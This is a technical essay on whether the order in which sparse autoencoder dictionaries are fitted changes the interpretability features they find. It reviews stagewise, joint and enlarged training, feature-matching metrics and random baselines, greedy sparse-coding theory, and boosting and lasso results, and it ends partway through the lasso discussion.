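# Does the order in which interpretability dictionaries are fitted change which features we see?

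## The question and the three ways of fitting a dictionary

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Researchers often interpret an activation by writing it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, called a dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is an atom, and an atom together with the rule for when it is active is a feature. People can name some features, such as one that responds to percent signs or one that responds to adverbs of frequency.

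Researchers can fit a dictionary to data in stages, train it all at once, or train it again at a larger size. If these procedures produce different features, then a statement such as "this model has a feature for X" is partly about the fitting procedure. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that changing only the random starting weights changes many of the features, so changing the procedure may do so too.

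### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious unit to study is the neuron, a single entry of the activation. Some neurons in image models respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout, but this is less common in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

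The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Each property has its own direction, and these directions are almost at right angles to each other. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but many more if small overlaps are allowed. The overlaps cause interference, meaning that when one property is present, properties with overlapping directions also appear slightly present. Interference does little harm if the properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping properties then seldom occur together.

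Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a small network to compress five true features (directions they had built into the data) into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse enough, it kept all five, spaced roughly like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature active at strength 1 registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. A small negative bias followed by a cut-off at zero removes this false signal.

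Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, even though there are no extra directions for a dictionary to find.

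### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the dictionary. Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries and let $m$ be the number of atoms, usually much larger than $n$. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder adds up the atoms in those proportions:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i + b_{dec}$$

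The atoms $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the columns of the decoder matrix. Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms together to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The reconstruction term measures the residual, which is what remains of the activation after subtracting $\hat{x}$. The sparsity term penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Atoms must stay at length one, because otherwise training could double every atom and halve every $f_i$, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers usually summarise the result with L0, the average number of features active on an input, and explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

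The function $\sigma$ decides which features are active. ReLU, the oldest rule, sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty for any further sparsity. Suppose an activation consists of one atom at strength $a$. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the penalty makes the SAE underestimate every feature even when it has found the right atom.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the others to zero. TopK forces the same number of active features on every input, even simple ones. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this constraint by keeping the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ inputs. If two inputs have values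 (9, 7, 5, 1) and (4, 2, 1, 0) and $k$ is 2, TopK keeps 9 and 7 from the first and 4 and 2 from the second, while BatchTopK keeps 9, 7 and 5 from the first and only 4 from the second. Since a feature's activity should not depend on which other inputs are in the batch, Bussmann and colleagues switched to a fixed threshold after training. They set it to the smallest positive value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

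### The three procedures

SAE training can end in many different places, because the loss has many local minima. That is why the route might matter at all.

Stagewise fitting trains one dictionary, freezes it, and trains the next on the residual. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, define it exactly, under the name boosting:

1. Set $r_1 = x$ for every activation in the training data.
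2. Train an SAE $g_j$ on $r_j$ with the usual loss, starting with $j = 1$.
3. Freeze $g_j$ and compute the new residual $r_{j+1} = r_j - g_j(r_j)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $J$ SAEs, and reconstruct $x$ as $g_1(r_1) + \dots + g_J(r_J)$.

Gadgil and colleagues prove that adding the reconstructions is equivalent to concatenating the dictionaries, so $J$ stages of $m$ atoms give one dictionary of $Jm$ atoms. The encoders do not combine as simply, because each one after the first takes as input what the earlier stages failed to reconstruct, both during and after training. Changing stage one therefore changes when every later feature fires, even if the later atoms stay the same. With TopK at every stage, an input can have up to $Jk$ active features.

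Joint training learns all atoms on one objective:

1. Choose the number of atoms and draw random starting weights for all of them.
2. For each batch of activations, compute the loss of the whole reconstruction and adjust every atom and every encoder weight.
3. Repeat until the training budget runs out.

The fair comparison for a stagewise dictionary is a jointly trained one with the same total number of atoms and a similar L0. Gadgil and colleagues use such an "expanded SAE" as their baseline.

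In joint training, too, some atoms can learn from the residual that others leave. Many atoms in a large SAE stop firing early in training, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% go dead when they took no countermeasures. To reduce this, they added a loss term that trains dead atoms to reconstruct the current residual. With this loss, and with encoder weights initialized as the transpose of the decoder's, only 7% of the atoms were dead in an SAE of 16 million atoms trained on GPT-4. The two procedures still differ because joint training does not freeze early atoms, so they can move in response to later ones.

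Enlargement replaces a dictionary by a bigger one, and it comes in two forms:

1. Take a trained dictionary of $m$ atoms and choose a larger size $M$.
2. To retrain, discard the old weights, draw new ones for all $M$ atoms and train jointly. To grow, keep the old atoms as starting values, add $M - m$ new ones and continue training.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared separately trained SAEs of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 atoms, on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) likewise trains a new SAE for every size. Researchers have to choose a dictionary's width without knowing how many features the network has, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Larger dictionaries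 tend to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

Strictly speaking, retraining has no fitting order, because the small dictionary doesn't influence the large one and they differ only in size. Growing does have an order, but it overlaps with the other procedures. It is stagewise fitting if the old atoms stay frozen and the new ones learn from the residual, and joint training from an unusual starting point if every atom can still change. Leask and colleagues use a method close to growing, which they call stitching. They insert atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error, without further training.

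### Four things called order

The word "order" has several uses in this literature. Fitting order, the sequence in which atoms are learned, is the subject here.

Selection order is the order in which atoms are picked from a finished dictionary to represent a single input. The SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) picks them by matching pursuit, an older signal-processing method. It selects the atom that best fits the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. Stagewise fitting also works on residuals, but it learns a new set of atoms at each stage, while matching pursuit, as Gadgil and colleagues point out, draws on the same dictionary at every step.

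Data order, the sequence in which training examples arrive, could affect the result of any of the three procedures, so careful studies hold it fixed. Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights.

Some jointly trained dictionaries have ranked atoms. A Matryoshka SAE, introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), must reconstruct the activation from its first $m_1$ atoms alone, again from its first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. This pushes general features towards the front, but the nested dictionaries all train at the same time, so an atom's rank does not show when it was learned. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) uses a similar objective to make dictionaries from separate runs more consistent, arguing that the plain loss does not rule out reordered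 features or near-mixtures of them.

### How to compare two sets of features

Most comparisons start from cosine similarity, which is 1 for two atoms that point the same way, 0 for atoms at right angles and −1 for atoms that point in opposite directions. An SAE's atoms have no natural numbering, so a comparison also needs a rule for pairing them.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. Paulo and Belrose run it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They count a feature as shared if it has the same partner in both runs, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. One-to-one matching suits dictionaries of equal size. If one dictionary has 768 atoms and the other has 1,536, at least half of the larger dictionary's atoms will have no partner, however similar the two dictionaries are.

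Mean maximum cosine is simpler. It finds each atom's highest cosine with any atom in the other dictionary, then averages these values. Several atoms can share the same best match. If one dictionary consists of three near-copies of a single atom in the other, the score is close to 1 even though the other's remaining atoms have no counterpart. In practice the two rules often agree. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that they gave almost the same matched set, with an overlap of 0.978. The stability score of Gadgil and colleagues is more lenient because it takes the best match across all the other runs, and a larger pool makes a good match easier to find.

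The 0.7 cut-off is a convention. Leask and colleagues used it for GPT-2 but, after exploratory analysis, lowered it to 0.4 for SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2.

Atom-by-atom matching can also miss structure that two dictionaries share. For example, suppose dictionary A has three atoms in a plane at 0°, 120° and 240°, and dictionary B has three in the same plane at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each atom of A is 60° from its nearest neighbours in B, so the best cosine is always 0.5 and no atoms match under the 0.7 rule. Yet both dictionaries span the plane, and either can build any vector in it from at most two atoms with positive coefficients. A unit vector at 30°, for instance, needs coefficients of 1.155 and 0.577 in either dictionary. If the data are spread evenly around the plane, rotating an SAE by 60° doesn't change its loss, so A and B fit equally well. If the data cluster along A's atoms,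 the loss is lower for A, because a unit vector at 0° needs one atom of A with a coefficient of 1 but two atoms of B with coefficients of 1 each, which doubles the sparsity penalty.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this case by training SAEs on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a common plane. SAEs with different seeds almost always recovered the other 80. A feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces these features spanned were more similar across runs than chance would explain.

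Subspace overlap is the measure that detects such agreement. For two subspaces of dimension $r$, with orthonormal bases $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, one common version is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\lVert Q_A^{\top} Q_B \rVert_F^2$$

that is, the sum of all squared cosines between the two bases, divided by $r$. It equals 1 for A and B above. The measure says nothing about whole dictionaries, because any dictionary with more atoms than dimensions will normally span the entire space, so it is useful only for chosen groups of atoms. Large groups score well by accident too: two unrelated subspaces of dimension $r$ in $n$ dimensions overlap by $r/n$ on average. The unstable atoms that Gerasimov and colleagues studied in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 0.6 of the full space, and at that size unrelated subspaces already overlap by roughly 0.6.

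The remaining approach is to compare what features do. Two features agree in function if they are active on the same inputs, or if swapping one for the other does not change the reconstruction or the model's output. High decoder cosine is a fair stand-in for this agreement. Leask and colleagues found that, above 0.5, it accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity between two SAEs. But features that point in different directions can still overlap in function. In the example of the plane, three quarters of the inputs that use A's atom at 0° also use B's atom at 60°. Because A and B rebuild every vector equally well, a test based only on the final reconstruction will rate them as the same.

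### Why comparisons need a random baseline

A cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what value to expect by chance. In the plane, a random direction's best cosine with any atom in dictionary A averages 0.83, and about 76% of random directions would count as "shared" at a threshold of 0.7. Chance cosines are much lower in higher dimensions. Among 256 random atoms in 64 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.34. For 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the size of a typical SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, the figure is about 0.09.

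In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs of 256 atoms on artificial data with 256 true features in 64 dimensions. The median best cosine lay between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings. These values were above the chance level of 0.34, so the atoms had moved towards the true features, but they were far below Plascencia's criterion of 0.95, and no run recovered the full set. Real activations need a stricter baseline because they favour some directions over others, and random atoms drawn with the same bias will match more often than evenly spread ones.

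Quality scores also need a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with the atoms or the encoder frozen at random values, or with each atom kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. These baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing for known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of the model's behaviour. Two procedures could therefore both score well on these tests without finding the same features, or any features that belong to the model.

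Dictionaries can also agree because they share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, began from the same random seed. If two copies of an atom start at the same point, drift in unrelated directions, and each end at a cosine of 0.8 with that point, their cosine with each other is still about 0.64. That similarity is close to the usual cut-off, even though it comes entirely from the shared start and not from the data.

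Agreement between two runs of the same procedure is another baseline for judging the effect of fitting order. If two jointly trained dictionaries with different seeds share half their atoms, and a stagewise dictionary shares half its atoms with each of them, stagewise fitting has made no difference detectable by this measure.

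## Theory: selecting features one at a time from a fixed dictionary

Order can change the result even when the atoms are already known and the only task is to decide which of them make up a given activation. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, and researchers usually want the one that uses the fewest atoms. Checking every combination is impractical, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 atoms from 1,000. Tropp (2004) notes in *Greed is Good* that the problem is NP-hard for unrestricted dictionaries, so no known method is fast in every case.

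Greedy methods avoid the search by choosing one atom at a time. They select atoms in sequence rather than fitting them in sequence, but like stagewise fitting they work on residuals, and with fixed atoms the effects of order are simple enough to work out exactly.

### Matching pursuit

Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, introduced the basic greedy method to describe signals with waveforms from a redundant dictionary. For an input $x$ and atoms of length one, it runs as follows:

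1. Set the residual $r_0 = x$.
2. At step $t$, compute the inner product of $r_{t-1}$ with every atom, and choose the atom $u_t$ for which it is largest in absolute value.
3. Use that inner product as the coefficient, $c_t = \langle r_{t-1}, u_t\rangle$, and subtract: $r_t = r_{t-1} - c_t u_t$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the residual is small enough or the allowed number of steps runs out.

Of all multiples of $u_t$, $c_t u_t$ is the closest to the residual, so each step removes as much error as a single atom can. The new residual is at right angles to the atom just chosen:

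$$\langle r_t, u_t\rangle = \langle r_{t-1}, u_t\rangle - c_t\langle u_t, u_t\rangle$$
$$= c_t - c_t = 0.$$

By Pythagoras, $\lVert r_{t-1}\rVert^2 = \lVert r_t\rVert^2 + c_t^2$, so the error never rises. The residual is guaranteed to be at right angles only to the latest atom. Subtracting the next atom can bring back a component along an earlier one, and matching pursuit may have to choose the earlier atom again.

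*Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) illustrated the problem with two atoms in a plane. For instance, with the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 and the input (1, 0.9), matching pursuit alternates between the two atoms forever. Each step after the first shrinks the residual by a factor of √2, but the residual never reaches zero, even though the two atoms can rebuild the input exactly.

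### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Pati and colleagues addressed this with orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects atoms by the same rule but refits all the coefficients after each choice, giving the least-squares approximation of $x$ from the atoms chosen so far. The residual is then orthogonal to all of those atoms, so the method never picks one twice. If the dictionary spans the $n$-dimensional space, the error reaches zero after at most $n$ steps.

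Refitting takes more computation per step. In a test with 351 wavelet atoms, Pati and colleagues found that orthogonal matching pursuit needed far fewer iterations than plain matching pursuit but three to eight times as much computation to reach a given error. But for a signal built from three of the atoms, the orthogonal version finished in three iterations, and the plain version needed about 20 times as much computation.

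Like stagewise fitting, matching pursuit never revises an earlier contribution. Orthogonal matching pursuit is between stagewise fitting and joint training, because it adjusts the earlier coefficients but keeps the atoms already chosen.

### An example with three atoms

Suppose the dictionary contains the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, and the input is (1, 0.9). Its inner product is 1 with the first axis, 0.9 with the second and 1.9/√2 ≈ 1.34 with the diagonal. Both greedy methods therefore select the diagonal first, which gives the approximation (0.95, 0.95) and leaves a residual of (0.05, −0.05).

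The two axes now tie at 0.05 in absolute value. Suppose both methods choose (1, 0). Matching pursuit subtracts 0.05 of it, which leaves (0, −0.05), and then needs the third atom with a coefficient of −0.05. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits both coefficients after the second choice, to 1.27 for the diagonal and 0.1 for (1, 0), and stops there.

If we force the method to take (1, 0) first, the residual is (0, 0.9). Its inner product is 0.9 with the second axis and 0.64 with the diagonal, so the method takes the second axis next, reaches zero error and never uses the diagonal.

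| Procedure | Diagonal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Sum of absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 1.34 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.44 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 1.27 | 0.10 | none | 1.37 |
| (1, 0) forced first | none | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 |

All three runs rebuild the input exactly. If the input came from the two axes, the greedy methods have found a diagonal feature that was not there. If it came from the diagonal and the first axis, the forced run has missed the more important of the two. We can't tell from the input alone which description is right, and counting atoms doesn't help, because two of the three descriptions use two atoms each.

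Small changes in the input can also change which atoms are selected. For an input (1, s) with s between 0 and 1, the algorithm selects the diagonal first only if (1 + s)/√2 is greater than 1, i.e. if s is above about 0.414. It selects the two axes for (1, 0.41), but the diagonal and one axis for (1, 0.42). Tropp notes more generally that the best approximation with a fixed number of atoms is a discontinuous function of the input, and that sometimes several approximations tie for best.

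Choosing all the atoms at once avoids the first step but does not remove the ambiguity. Basis pursuit, the standard method for this, finds the exact description with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, the same quantity that a ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty measures. Here the sum is 1.37 for the diagonal and (1, 0) and 1.90 for the two axes, so basis pursuit picks the diagonal and (1, 0), as orthogonal matching pursuit does. It does so because an atom lying between two others can represent their sum with a smaller total coefficient. The penalty would therefore favour the diagonal just as strongly if the axes were the true features.

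SAEs add the constraint that feature activities cannot be negative. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes a matching-pursuit SAE that picks the atom with the largest signed inner product, so it never picks one whose inner product is strongly negative. In the example, this rule takes the diagonal and then 0.05 of (1, 0). It stalls at (1, 0.95) because only a negative amount of some atom could reduce the error further.

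### When the greedy path does not matter

For some dictionaries these problems cannot arise, provided the input uses few enough atoms. One requirement is that the sparse description be unique. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a combination of the others. Every combination of $k$ atoms has a unique $k$-atom description exactly when

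$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{spark}.$$

This is because, if two different sets of $k$ atoms rebuild the same input, subtracting one description from the other gives a combination of at most $2k$ atoms that equals zero, so the spark is at most $2k$. In the example, any two atoms are linearly independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3 and only one-atom descriptions are unique.

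Computing the spark is itself NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, point out, so researchers turn to coherence. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, and computing it takes only a comparison of every pair. Tropp proved that orthogonal matching pursuit recovers every combination of $k$ atoms if

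$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{\mu} + 1\right), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \mu < \tfrac{1}{2k-1}.$$

A short argument gives the same bound. Let $x$ be a combination of $k$ atoms, and let $b$ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. The inner product of $x$ with that coefficient's atom is at least $|b|(1 - (k-1)\mu)$, because each of the other $k-1$ atoms can cancel at most $|b|\mu$ of it. The inner product of $x$ with an atom outside the set is at most $|b|k\mu$. The greedy rule therefore chooses from the right set whenever $1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which rearranges to the condition above. After refitting, the residual is still a combination of the same $k$ atoms, so the argument applies again at the next step. The method never repeats an atom, so it finds all $k$ after $k$ steps.

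In the example, $\mu$ is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and the bound is about 1.21, so the guarantee covers $k = 1$ but not $k = 2$. Guaranteeing recovery of two atoms requires coherence below 1/3, so every pair of atoms must be more than 70.5° apart, but the diagonal is only 45° from each axis.

The weaker condition $\mu(k-1) < 1$ does not guarantee uniqueness, although Wang and colleagues state that it does. The example satisfies it, with $\mu = 0.71$ and $k = 2$, yet the input has several two-atom descriptions. The condition ensures that any $k$ atoms are linearly independent, but uniqueness requires that any $2k$ atoms be linearly independent.

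Coherence depends only on the worst pair of atoms in the dictionary. Tropp also gives a sharper test, the exact recovery condition, for a particular set of active atoms. The test approximates each atom outside the set as well as possible with the atoms inside, then adds up the absolute coefficients. If the total is below 1 for every outside atom, orthogonal matching pursuit recovers any input built from the set. With the two axes active, approximating the diagonal takes 0.71 of each, a total of 1.41, so the condition fails. Tropp shows that if the condition fails even though $k$-atom descriptions are unique, some input built from the set will lead the greedy rule to a wrong first choice, after which $k$ steps are not enough.

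The exact recovery condition is also sufficient for basis pursuit, which chooses all the atoms together. When the condition holds, choosing atoms one at a time gives the same atoms with the same coefficients as basis pursuit. This is the clearest case in which the theory supports treating a decomposition as a property of the input and its dictionary rather than of how the atoms were chosen.

The risk of picking a wrong atom is greatest in the early steps. Herzet, Soussen and colleagues (2012), in *Coherence-based Partial Exact Recovery Condition for OMP/OLS*, showed that the coherence requirement loosens once the method has picked some correct atoms. Their relaxed condition is also necessary in the worst case.

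### How fast the error falls

Separate results describe how quickly greedy methods reduce the error. They usually assume that $x$ is a combination of atoms whose absolute coefficients have a finite sum, and $V$ is the smallest such sum. For (1, 0.9) in the example, $V$ is 1.37. Some approximation with $t$ atoms always has an error of at most $V t^{-1/2}$, and no faster rate holds for all dictionaries. Orthogonal matching pursuit achieves this rate up to a constant factor.

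Plain matching pursuit converges more slowly than the orthogonal version. DeVore and Temlyakov (1996), in *Some remarks on greedy algorithms*, proved an upper bound of $V t^{-1/6}$. Later work raised the exponent from 1/6 to 11/62 and then to about 0.182, while slow examples showed that it could not exceed 0.27 and later 0.1898. Klusowski and Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Convergence Rates for Matching Pursuit*, closed the gap by constructing dictionaries that rule out any exponent above about 0.182. At these rates, cutting the bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps with the orthogonal version and about 310,000 times as many with the plain one.

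If matching pursuit subtracts only a fixed fraction of each coefficient, the guaranteed exponent improves. It approaches about 0.305 as the fraction approaches zero, but the constant in front of the bound then grows without limit. *On the rate of convergence of greedy algorithms* (Temlyakov, 2023) bounds the error by a product of two norms of the input instead of $V$ alone, and by this measure plain matching pursuit is as good as the orthogonal version.

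We cannot identify the selected atoms from any of these rates. All three runs in the example end at zero error, so a theorem about error cannot distinguish them. In *Optimal Convergence Rates for the Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm*, Siegel and Xu (2021) obtained rates faster than $t^{-1/2}$ for dictionaries whose possible mixtures can be covered closely by a small number of balls. Their proof places no limit on coherence, so the error can fall quickly even with a dictionary full of near-copies, where the choice between atoms is most arbitrary. They also give an example in which the $V$ of the orthogonal method's approximations has no upper limit. Large coefficients can cancel each other, so even the strength assigned to an atom may mean little.

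In Klusowski and Siegel's worst case, the input is a combination of just two atoms, which are nearly parallel and have large coefficients of opposite sign. Matching pursuit never selects either of them. It selects an endless series of other atoms, each slightly better aligned with the current residual than either of the two, and its error still goes to zero. Orthogonal matching pursuit uses the same selection rule, so it makes the same wrong first choice. An SAE could not combine this pair in the same way, since its activities are never negative, but the construction proves that an error approaching zero does not show that a method has found the atoms that built the input.

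### How far the guarantees reach for learned features

The recovery guarantees do identify atoms, but an SAE dictionary is too crowded for them. For $m$ atoms in $n$ dimensions, the coherence cannot fall below

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}.$$

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, and kept 80 features active on each input. The formula gives a coherence of at least 0.0138, so Tropp's bound could cover at most 36 active features, even if the atoms were spread as evenly as possible. Covering 80 would need a coherence below 0.0063. The guarantee is weaker for larger dictionaries. Among 73,728 random atoms in the same space, the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.13, so the guarantee covers at most four active features.

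Greedy selection can still succeed when the guarantee doesn't apply, because the bound has to hold for the least favourable combination of atoms. The condition for uniqueness is also much easier to satisfy than the condition for recovery. If the atoms are in general position, so that any 2,304 of them are independent, the spark is 2,305 and exact descriptions with up to 1,152 atoms are unique. An exact 80-atom description would therefore be the only one of its size, but the coherence bound doesn't guarantee that a greedy method or basis pursuit will find it.

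The exactness requirement is a bigger obstacle. Tropp shows that exact combinations of fewer than $n$ atoms form a set of measure zero, so an activation with even a little generic noise is not one of them. For inexact inputs, Tropp proves a weaker result that uses cumulative coherence, the largest total absolute cosine between one atom and $k$ others. If cumulative coherence is below 1/2 and every choice so far has been correct, the next atom chosen belongs to the best $k$-atom approximation as long as the current error is still several times that approximation's error.

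With $k = 10$ and a cumulative coherence of 0.25, the factor is about 5.6. Before the first choice, the current error is the length of the whole input, so the theorem guarantees even the first atom only if the best ten atoms account for at least about 97% of the input's squared length. Once the greedy error falls below 5.6 times the best achievable error, the theorem no longer covers the remaining choices. If several approximations tie for best, the atoms that the theorem guarantees belong to all of them.

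A single pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.5 limits the coherence guarantee to one active feature, however well separated the other atoms are. We should expect such pairs where a network represents related concepts. *From Flat to Hierarchical* considers hierarchies in which a parent concept is at right angles to its children, while the children of one parent overlap. When a larger SAE splits a broad feature into narrower ones, the new atoms may well point in similar directions too.

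Cumulative coherence can guarantee recovery of larger combinations of atoms than the cosine of the most similar pair can, if each atom has only a few close neighbours. Tropp's example is an infinite sequence of atoms in which the cosine between two atoms is 0.2 raised to the power of their distance in the sequence. The coherence is 0.2, which guarantees recovery only for combinations of at most two atoms. But the cosines between one atom and all the others sum to at most 0.5, which guarantees recovery of any finite combination.

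Selecting atoms by residual also tolerates more correlation between them than selecting them all in one pass, as an ordinary SAE does. By the same argument as before, a one-pass method that keeps the $k$ atoms with the largest inner products is guaranteed to succeed if $(2k-1)\mu$ is smaller than the ratio of the weakest active coefficient to the strongest. Orthogonal matching pursuit only needs $(2k-1)\mu$ to be smaller than 1, because it removes the strong atoms before it looks for the weak ones. With $k = 5$ and $\mu = 0.05$, orthogonal matching pursuit is guaranteed to succeed whatever the coefficients, while the one-pass method loses its guarantee when the weakest feature is less than 45% as strong as the strongest. A trained encoder can do better than raw inner products, but Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass SAEs still favour nearly orthogonal dictionaries. On images of handwritten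 digits, their matching-pursuit SAE learned a more coherent dictionary than four ordinary SAEs did, yet the atoms it selected for each image were less coherent.

Costa and colleagues also cite a guarantee for dictionaries in which strong correlations stay within small groups of atoms. Matching pursuit can then converge exponentially fast and recover the active components, even if the coherence of the whole dictionary is high. The guarantee suits a dictionary of families of related features, as long as few members of a family are active together. The three atoms in the plane are such a family, but a greedy method that finds the right plane will still replace the two axes with the diagonal whenever both axes are active at similar strengths.

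## Theory: learning components in sequence, from boosting to dictionaries

Unlike matching pursuit, stagewise fitting has to learn its atoms as well as select them. The closest theory comes from regression, which predicts a number from a set of measurements. A regression model built one component at a time can predict almost as well as one whose components are all fitted together, even though the two models give the components different weights.

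### Boosting as repeated fitting to residuals

Boosting builds a predictor as a sum of simple functions. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, wrote each stage as a small optimization problem. Let $F_{m-1}$ be the predictor so far and $h(x; a)$ a simple function with adjustable parameters $a$, such as a small decision tree. With squared error, stage $m$ solves

$$(\beta_m, a_m) = \arg\min_{\beta,\, a} \sum_i \big(y_i - F_{m-1}(x_i) - \beta\, h(x_i; a)\big)^2$$

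and sets $F_m = F_{m-1} + \beta_m h(\cdot\,; a_m)$. Since $y_i - F_{m-1}(x_i)$ is the current residual, each stage is a least-squares fit to whatever the earlier stages missed. It learns a new component as well as its weight, and later stages change neither. Friedman contrasts this with stepwise methods, which readjust the earlier terms whenever a new one enters. The boosted SAEs of Gadgil and colleagues follow the same scheme with a whole dictionary at each stage.

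For some fitting methods we can write down the result of all the stages at once. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, considered methods that turn a vector of targets $y$ into fitted values $Sy$, where $S$ is a fixed matrix. One fit leaves the residual $(I-S)y$, a second leaves $(I-S)^2y$, and so on. After $m$ fits the prediction is therefore

$$\big(I - (I-S)^m\big)\,y.$$

If $S$ shrinks some component of the targets to 0.3 of its size, two fits recover 0.51 of that component and ten fits recover 0.97. If $S$ is a projection, it either keeps or removes each component entirely, and further fits change nothing. For example, ordinary least squares leaves a residual at right angles to every predictor, so a second regression on the same predictors returns zero. A later stage can contribute only if the earlier fit was too weak or the new stage has access to new components.

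Like these results, the main theorem of *Boosting for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (Bühlmann, 2006) concerns predictions. It shows that boosting with squared error converges to the true regression function even when the number of predictors grows almost exponentially with the sample size, provided the sum of the true coefficients' absolute values stays bounded. In signal-processing terms, boosting can remove noise from a signal using a very overcomplete dictionary, which is a weaker result than finding the atoms that make up the signal.

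### Forward stagewise regression and the lasso

To follow individual components, we can fix the list of predictors and make each stage very small. Forward stagewise regression starts with every coefficient at zero. It finds the predictor most correlated with the residual, moves that predictor's coefficient by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the correlation, and repeats. The lasso fits all the coefficients together:

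$$\min_\beta\ \Big\lVert y - \sum_j \beta_j x_j \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j |\beta_j| \le t.$$

Raising the limit $t$ from zero traces a path of solutions. A ReLU SAE penalizes the same sum that $t$ limits, so comparing the two paths shows the effect of fitting in sequence when the atoms are fixed and both methods favour sparse solutions.

Efron, Hastie and colleagues (2004), in *Least Angle Regression*, ran the lasso and forward stagewise regression on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. After 6,000 small steps, the stagewise coefficients had followed almost the same paths as the lasso coefficients, with slight differences near the end. They attributed the similarity to a shared geometry, in which both methods advance by a compromise among the predictors currently most correlated with the residual. But the lasso requires each coefficient to have the same sign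 as its predictor's correlation with the residual, whereas forward stagewise regression requires every change to the coefficient to have that sign. The lasso can therefore shrink a coefficient that it increased earlier, while forward stagewise regression can do so only if the correlation changes sign.

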